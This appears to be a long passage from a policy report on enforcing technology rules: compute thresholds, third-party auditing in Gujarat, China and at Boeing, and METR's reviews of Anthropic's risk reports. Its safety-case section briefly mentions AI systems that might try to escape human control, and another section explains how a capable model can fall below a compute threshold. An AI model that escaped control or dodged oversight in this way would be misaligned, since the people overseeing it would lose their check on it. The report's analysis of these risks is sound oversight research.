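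There are good reasons to think the controls slowed Chinese developers anyway. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Companies would also be unlikely to pay smugglers' prices if they could get equally good chips at home.

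Despite the controls, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits, and then built on V3 to make R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At that rate, the 750 chips that a Chinese company may now rent abroad without a licence could do the job in about five months. Today's leading models take far more computation, so the rental limit still matters to anyone trying to match them. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers and raised their expenses, but nobody can observe how fast they would have moved with unrestricted access to chips, so estimates of the delay depend heavily on assumptions.

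### Lines for AI models

A compute threshold applies the same idea to an AI model instead of a chip. A developer who trains a model using more than a set amount of computation has legal duties. Lawmakers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

The EU's AI Act has two such lines. Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, the European Commission normally treats a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, as a general-purpose model, whose developer must document it and publish a summary of the training data. Above $10^{25}$, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who fail in these duties, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU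 AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The Commission chose it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. An early draft set the lower threshold at $10^{22}$, but the Commission raised it tenfold before it came into use, after deciding that the smaller models in its sample were mostly academic projects that the law should not cover.

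In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to developers of models above the same threshold, with heavier duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures. The revenue test exempts small firms from the heavier duties, even a start-up that has a very powerful model but few customers.

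### How a capable model slips below the line

Algorithms improve, so a developer needs less computation each year to reach the same result. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5, a factor of 200. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 4 and better methods for the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7 per year. This rate is only an example, and language models may improve at a different one.

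Suppose a model today needs $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of training, four times the EU's upper line, before it can give real help to someone attacking a power grid. If training methods become 2.7 times more efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model below the line after about 17 months.

The developer can also use more computation after training, by letting the model reason at length before it answers. Suppose that reasoning for a hundred times as long improves the answers as much as ten times the training would. A model trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would then match the larger one on hard questions. The extra computation happens while someone is using the model, so it does not count towards the threshold.

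| How the developer reaches the same capability | Training computation (FLOP) | Above the EU's upper line? |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, quick answers | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
| Methods one year from now | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |
| Methods two years from now | $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| Today's methods, long reasoning | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| Methods one year from now, long reasoning | $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ | No |

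DeepSeek-V3 rivalled the leading American models of its day, yet its estimated training computation was about a third of the EU's upper threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each fragment of training text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations (FLOP).

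Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the shift to reasoning could make the number in the law a poor measure of capability. The Act counts "cumulative" training, which can include later rounds that teach a model to reason, but Caputo doubts that the phrase will cover every new source of capability. The Commission has closed another gap, which involved distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The computation behind the larger model now counts toward the smaller one's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

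Meanwhile, cheaper hardware pushes more ordinary models over the line, so a fixed threshold can cover models it shouldn't while still missing ones it should catch. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass $10^{25}$ within months.

### The case for a crude filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept all this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that the number should be an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, and should not by itself decide what a developer must do to make a model safe. Some mistakes at the filtering stage are acceptable if someone corrects them later.

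The AI Act allows mistakes in both directions to be corrected. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above the line can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as a systemic risk. Mistakes below the line are harder to correct. A developer whose model is wrongly included has a strong reason to object, and must contact the Commission within two weeks anyway. Nobody has a comparable reason to report a dangerous model below the line, so the Commission has to find it. Caputo thinks this works while a few well-known companies lead the field, but would work much less well if many more caught up.

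Regulators could instead test what a model can do. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a reply to the Commission's consultation, calls such tests the best measure but accepts that a compute threshold could offer legal certainty in the near term. A threshold can also be applied earlier, because developers plan large training runs well in advance and know before they start whether they will cross it, whereas they can test a model only once it exists.

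The number is harder to check than it looks. A police officer can measure a car's speed from the roadside, but usually only the developer knows how much computation a training run used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about this. Without that capacity, the threshold costs little to enforce mainly because the regulator accepts the developer's own figure.

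The other standard defence is to update the number, which the Commission is legally required to do when technology requires it. But people who call the threshold outdated disagree about which way to move it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower it. Raising the threshold releases harmless models but also lets through more of the dangerous ones, so the Commission would have to rely more on designating individual models. Lowering it does the reverse. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to any change, and the threshold is still $10^{25}$.

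*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends regular reviews, faster rulemaking, and a statement of purpose in the law itself so that courts can interpret an awkward definition sensibly, but its evidence for these remedies is mixed. Agencies often treat reviews as a formality, and hardly anyone has studied whether statements of purpose work. Fast rulemaking has a better record, since BIS needed only about a year to close the gap that Nvidia had found. But when rules change often, a company planning a data centre that will run for ten years has to guess what the limit will be in year three, and the bureau rewriting the rules has fewer people left to enforce them.

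## Can the checking be left to auditors and to the firms themselves?

An agency without enough inspectors can delegate inspections to private auditors or to the firms themselves. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work it left to manufacturers. The pollution board in the Indian state of Gujarat regulates about 20,000 plants and relies on private auditors to measure emissions from many of the dirtier ones. Regulators also delegate because they know less than the firms do. For example, the engineers who designed an aircraft's flight controls are likely to understand them better than a visiting official does.

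The enforcement model assumes that inspectors will report the breaches they find. But a private auditor may lose a customer for reporting one, and an employee may lose a promotion. Delegating the checking also adds a level to the hierarchy, so some control is lost even when everyone is honest.

### Letting the firm write the plan

Under management-based regulation, each firm writes its own safety plan. Coglianese and Lazer recommend this only where simpler rules won't work. If a regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it should limit the harm and let firms choose their methods. If the firms are much alike, it can find one technique that works and require it everywhere. Neither condition holds in food processing, where factories make thousands of different products and contamination is hard to spot in a finished tin.

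Whether firms can check themselves also depends largely on whether they want what the public wants. An explosion would destroy a chemical company's own plant, so the company has a reason to plan seriously for one. It has less reason to worry about fumes that drift over a neighbouring town. In that case, inspectors have to judge a plan written by people who know more than they do and want to keep its cost down.

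Planning can still do some good. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared manufacturing plants in 14 US states that had planning rules for toxic chemicals with plants elsewhere. The rules cut reported releases by nearly 30%, but the effect faded after about six years, perhaps because firms found the cheap savings the first time they looked. Massachusetts, one of the 14, required firms to write a plan but not to carry it out. Because the plants reported their own releases, some of the drop may have come from changes in reporting.

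AI developers fit Coglianese and Lazer's description fairly well, since nobody can directly measure a model's chance of causing a disaster. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act accordingly requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but someone still has to check whether they do.

### Auditors who work for the polluter

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent the results to the state's pollution board. No auditor could keep the same plant for more than three years. An auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report, and a plant that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than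 it cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They took all 473 plants that needed a private audit in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of them for new rules, which ran for two years:

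- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A technical agency went back without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more.

The other plants kept the old system, but toward the end of the experiment the same agencies made surprise visits to a sample of them too. At these plants, 29% of audits reported a reading below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have attracted more attention.

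The new rules reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below the repeat readings. Auditors under the new rules reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, closing 50% to 70% of that gap. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

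About six months after the last audit, average plant pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the board kept those for plants far above the limit.

In the enforcement model, an auditor lies if the gain from lying, $g$, exceeds the expected penalty, $pf$. Under the old system, the gain was the plant's future business, and the chance of exposure, $p$, was close to zero. Random assignment removed the prospect of future business, repeat visits raised $p$ to about 0.2 for each reading, and linking pay to accuracy meant that auditors could lose income for inaccurate readings.

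A plant could still offer a bribe to whichever auditor turned up. Suppose it offers $1,000 and a repeat visit always exposes the lie. The auditor would refuse only if exposure cost them more than $5,000. At the old average price of about $500 an audit, $5,000 is the fee for ten audits, or two thirds of what a team could earn in a year at the legal maximum of 15 plants. A small fine would therefore not deter the auditor, though the threat of losing the whole business could.

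The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show which of them produced the effect. Duflo and colleagues found some non-randomized evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The repeat visits are probably the hardest part to do without, since nobody can reward accuracy without measuring it.

More government inspections were a poor substitute. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another Gujarat experiment, in which the same four economists doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants and compliance barely improved. Inspectors sent at random found fewer extreme violators than inspectors who chose where to go. The economists estimated that visits to plants the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

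### Monitors who want other work

China tried a similar separation of auditor and audited nationwide. Its central government judges city leaders partly by their air quality, and until 2016 the cities ran their own monitoring stations. The stations were automatic, but some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose by tender and paid directly. It gave each firm cities scattered over several provinces so that no firm would grow too close to local officials.

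The reform left the cities free to hire the same firms for other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the probability that a city had given a contract to the firm monitoring it rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted at the next National People's Congress. There was no effect in cities whose leaders were 58 or older, and so too close to retirement for promotion.

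After a city signed such a contract, its stations recorded cleaner air, but satellite data showed no change. Officials also took less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms 30 to 45 kilometres away. Action over noise and water pollution did not change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's gains in the cities with these contracts. At the upper end of that range, those cities would have done better without the reform.

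This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's, because cities chose when to sign and satellite readings are imprecise. But it is hard to explain why a contract for other work would reduce the pollution measured at ground level and not the pollution measured by satellite. The evidence also makes the Gujarat result look a little fragile, since two years may have been too short for plants to start hiring their assigned auditors as consultants. A ban on side contracts would be the obvious remedy, but Fisman and colleagues suspect that it might have deterred firms from bidding to run the stations.

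### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

The FAA delegates to people even closer to the firm. It authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve designs on its behalf, while the manufacturers still pay them. Boeing certified much of the 737 MAX this way. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing by late 2016.

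The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was pitching up too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House committee blamed the aircraft's two crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions, its secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would be catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey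 in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. Boeing also made the software much more powerful late in the design, and the inspector general found that key FAA officials did not know.

The FAA would not necessarily have caught the problem by doing the work itself. Its reviewers would still have depended on Boeing for the facts, and the committee also found that some FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour. An expert panel set up by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound overall, and American airlines had seen very few passenger deaths in the previous decade under much the same system. Congress kept delegation, but a law of December 2020 gave the FAA a say over which individuals act on its behalf and prohibited company managers from interfering with them.

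### Offices, manuals and audits of manuals

Private checking can fail even when nobody lies. Under vague laws, firms can respond with symbolic compliance, meaning policies, offices and paperwork that signal obedience while conduct changes little. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how American employers reacted to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but did not explain what employers had to do, so they created equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers had, in effect, helped set the standard by which they were judged.

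Scholars of privacy disagree about whether the same thing happened in technology companies. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers, who described privacy as part of how their companies made decisions. Ari Waldman also interviewed engineers and designers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found that little of this reached the people building the products. He later argued that many privacy offices mainly produce records that a regulator will accept. Neither study used a random sample. Privacy officers have a reason to overrate their influence, and engineers who agree to talk to a critic may be unhappier than most.

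In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued more broadly that auditors who cannot examine everything an organisation does will examine its system for checking itself. They confirm that a procedure exists, that somebody signed the form and that a manager reviewed the signature. This kind of checking is easy to extend to many firms, but only because the auditor no longer looks at conduct. Power drew mostly on British public services and accounting, and he did not measure how often audits check procedures without examining conduct. New York City's required audits of hiring software may have the same weakness.

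The Gujarat experiment supports Power's view of the old system, where some auditors apparently measured nothing, but it also shows that audits don't have to be like that. Compliance offices aren't always for show either. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making a specific person or committee responsible for increasing it did more. A regulator looking only at the organisation chart could not tell which compliance offices were useful.

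### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor looks for flaws in it. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires the operator to state its reasoning.

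A safety case can also become the sort of paperwork Power described. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for it not long before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competently prepared safety case would have found the danger. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave thought that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

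*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer could make for an AI system's safety: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it gets harder to make as systems improve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that companies' claims are ready for outsiders to verify. The claims rarely take a standard form that a test could prove false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. An auditor hired to check such claims may be able to check little more than whether the company followed its own procedure.

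### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues, as in a safety case, that the danger from its systems is low. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has reviewed several of them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, so it has less reason to please the company it reviews than Gujarat's auditors had. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give METR access and free use of their models. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because of flaws in a staff survey.

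METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing.

In a larger review, from mid-August to late October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, data on training, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small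 number of items as too sensitive.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. According to NDTV, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

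The figure of 1.97 is below 2, so the public statement was not false on that indicator. A single number just under a limit proves nothing about intent, whereas the evidence in Gujarat was a pattern of such readings across many reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, and adds only that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

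METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one unusually large training run could account for part of the jump in test scores, and that allowing for it gives about 1.4. METR had other evidence that the acceleration was real, but most of it is missing from the public version of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where its findings depended on redacted material, but not what the material was.

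Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some force. Unlike publishing a factory's smoke readings, publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk that worried METR. That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but it doesn't rule out showing it to a second reviewer sworn to secrecy.

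The episode is good evidence that outside reviewers can find things the public cannot. Without METR, readers would not have known how close the private estimate was to the threshold. Within days of the assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from future models. METR may have hastened that admission, although the company was already preparing its own analysis.

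But unlike the technical agency in Gujarat, METR worked from records and interviews that Anthropic supplied, because it neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models. It could compare the public report with the private one because Anthropic provided both. A company with something to hide might have provided less or invited a different reviewer.

Two weeks before this review ended, Anthropic gave METR better terms for separate work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware and office space and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can still require narrow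 redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge a redaction in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants once did. Under a system closer to the Gujarat reform, a public body would assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. But this requires a supply of qualified evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and few other organisations could have done the same work. Until more can, it will be hard to distinguish a developer that disagreed with its evaluator from one that couldn't find another.

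## How well have privacy and AI laws been enforced?

New York City makes employers hire auditors to check some hiring software for bias. The European Union has a much broader privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It also has an AI Act, which it began to enforce fully against developers of large models only in August 2026.

| | Local Law 144 | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
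| In force | Since July 2023 | Since May 2018 | In stages since February 2025 |
| Who must obey | Employers and employment agencies that screen people in New York City with certain software | Nearly any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU | Companies that develop, sell or use AI in the EU |
| Who enforces it | One city department | National privacy authorities | The European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models, and mostly national authorities for other systems |
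| Largest fine | $1,500 per violation per day | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | For developers of general-purpose models, €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

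The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. In the city's example, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.84. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

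Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same program. One gives the program's score a weight of 40% and the interview and CV 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives all three equal weight and doesn't need one, but an outsider can't see the weights either company uses.

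In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The other 253 may not have broken the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

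The results that employers did post looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, if not most, would fall short. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while published evidence of bias could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case. Employers may therefore save money by breaking the law, even if every violation is detected.

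The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One company could account for several of these. All 32 companies had posted audits, so neither count covers employers that posted nothing.

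The department mostly waited for complaints, and National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A better hotline would help, but rejected candidates seldom know that software scored them, let alone how it scored other candidates.

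The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to look for violations on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power. The department had also made little use of the city's technology office, which was available to help with technical questions.

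Even a careful reading of the posted audits would not settle whether the tools are fair. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They showed that many tools could have ratios below 0.8 if applicants whose race or sex is unknown were counted. The city's worked example leaves out 250 such applicants. If 40 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.76.

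There is little evidence on whether the law changed how employers hire. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped short of using such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. Nobody knows how many other employers did the same, or whether their candidates were treated more fairly as a result.

The department now has a more aggressive commissioner and more money. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has 450 staff, plans to add 71, and has a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million. Its $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay, announced in September 2026, shows that it can take on a large company. But that case was easier in one respect, because delivery workers can see what they were paid.

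### Eight years of the GDPR

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the privacy authority of the country where it has its main European office. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute.

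The system spares companies from answering to every national authority separately. But Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission, the regulator of a country of about five million people, leads most of the biggest cases. In 2024 it had about 250 staff and a budget of roughly €28 million, which is less than two hours of Meta's revenue that year.

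Cases can be very slow. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator announced its decisions in January 2023. It had proposed fining Meta between €28 million and €36 million over Facebook, but other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator, and the fine rose to €210 million. This extra review took time, but it let other countries correct what they saw as a lenient draft. From April 2027, a regulation adopted in November 2025 will normally give the lead authority in a cross-border case 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases.

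The law firm DLA Piper's January 2026 survey counted about €1.2 billion in GDPR fines during 2025 and €7.1 billion since 2018, more than half of which Ireland imposed. By early 2026 Ireland had reportedly collected only about €20 million of its more than €4 billion in fines, mainly because companies appeal and an Irish fine is not payable until a court confirms it.

Fines are also rare. In January 2025 noyb calculated from official statistics for 2018 to 2023 that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities ended in a fine. The share ranged from well under 1% in France and the Netherlands to several percent in a few smaller countries such as Slovakia, so national budgets are probably not the whole explanation. noyb files many complaints and has an interest in showing that regulators are timid, and a case can end well without a fine if the company agrees to delete someone's data. But even if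 every fine were 4% of annual turnover, a 1.3% chance of being fined would make the expected fine per case only about 0.05% of turnover. The expected fine per breach would be lower, because most breaches never become a case.

Cookie banners are one of the few areas where outsiders can measure compliance. EU law requires a website to get consent before it tracks visitors, and refusing should be as easy as accepting. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens et al., 2025) covers about 254,000 websites in 31 countries. Two thirds had a banner, but only 15% met minimal legal requirements, mostly because the others offered no proper way to refuse. The study found little sign that fines or official guidance had improved compliance. Compliance depended more on which company supplied the banner, and three suppliers had 37% of the market. A regulator could therefore correct many websites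 at once by acting against the suppliers.

A working "reject" button doesn't guarantee that a website respects the visitor's choice either. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) used software to click through the banners on about 97,000 websites and record what the sites did next. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected their data anyway. Checking only the banner, which is a proxy for respecting people's choices, would have missed this.

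A small research team can run such a test, so regulators could too. Some already pursue cookie cases vigorously. In September 2025 the French authority fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly or wholly over cookies. The authority could act without waiting for Ireland because cookies also fall under an older privacy law that has no lead authority.

The GDPR did lead companies to store less data. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer and colleagues compared European companies with similar American ones and found that, two years after the law took effect, the European companies were storing 26% less data than they would have without it. They estimated that the law raised the cost of data by about 20% on average. Storing less data is close to what legislators wanted, but it doesn't show that companies properly handled the data they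 kept.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut the number of outside technology companies they used by about 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect, but the number was back to its original level by the end of 2018. No authority had yet imposed a very large GDPR fine, and one plausible explanation is that websites at first expected stricter enforcement than they got.

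The GDPR seems to have hurt small companies disproportionately. While websites were using fewer suppliers, they mostly dropped smaller ones, and Google's relative position improved. Janssen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Many of the apps that left had few users, and some may have been intrusive, so the loss to the public was smaller than the count suggests. The drop in new apps is harder to dismiss, because some that were never released might have become popular. In May 2025 the Commission proposed exempting most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from the GDPR's record-keeping duties unless their use of data is high-risk.

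### The AI Act's first months

The AI Act's bans on certain practices, such as manipulative AI that causes serious harm, have applied since February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry labels took effect on 2 August 2026.

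The strictest rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing were due to start on the same day. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards for companies to follow weren't ready. Many countries had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their enforcers. The same amendments added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

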